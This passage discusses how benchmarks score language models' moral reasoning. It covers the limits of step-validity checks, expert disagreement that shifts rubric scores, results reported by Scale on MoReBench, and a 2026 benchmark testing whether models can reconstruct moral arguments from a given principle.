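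A step check could pass an answer that makes no trade-off. Suppose a model argued that a tutor ought to do whatever best promotes learning, that giving less help would best promote learning, and that the tutor therefore ought to give less help. The step is valid, but the argument never mentions the tournament, and considering the tournament might lead someone to reject the first premise. A checklist could detect the omission if an expert had decided beforehand that the tournament mattered.

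People can disagree about such decisions. Most would agree that a chess tutor should consider an upcoming tournament, but suppose a dilemma is about catch-and-release angling. An expert who is convinced that fish suffer might give +3 to a criterion about mentioning their suffering, while a sceptic might give it +1 or leave it out. The same response would then get different scores because the experts disagree about whether fish suffer, even if every step in it is valid.

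Scale reports that the largest models in a family did not consistently beat the medium-sized ones on the benchmark, whereas larger models were usually better at judging the rated critiques. The tasks differ enough to explain this, because a model can be good at comparing two objections it is given but bad at thinking of every consideration on an expert's list.

Graders have less to decide when the moral starting point is fixed. *MoReBench* has a companion dataset, MoReBench-Theory, for reasoning grounded in moral theories. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on a small, preliminary benchmark with a similar aim, described in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* Unlike most evaluations of moral reasoning, which they say measure what a model values, theirs is meant to measure whether a model can take a moral principle, identify what matters in a situation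 and set out the steps from premises to a verdict. A utilitarian and a critic of utilitarianism could use the same answer key for that task, provided they agreed about what the principle implies.
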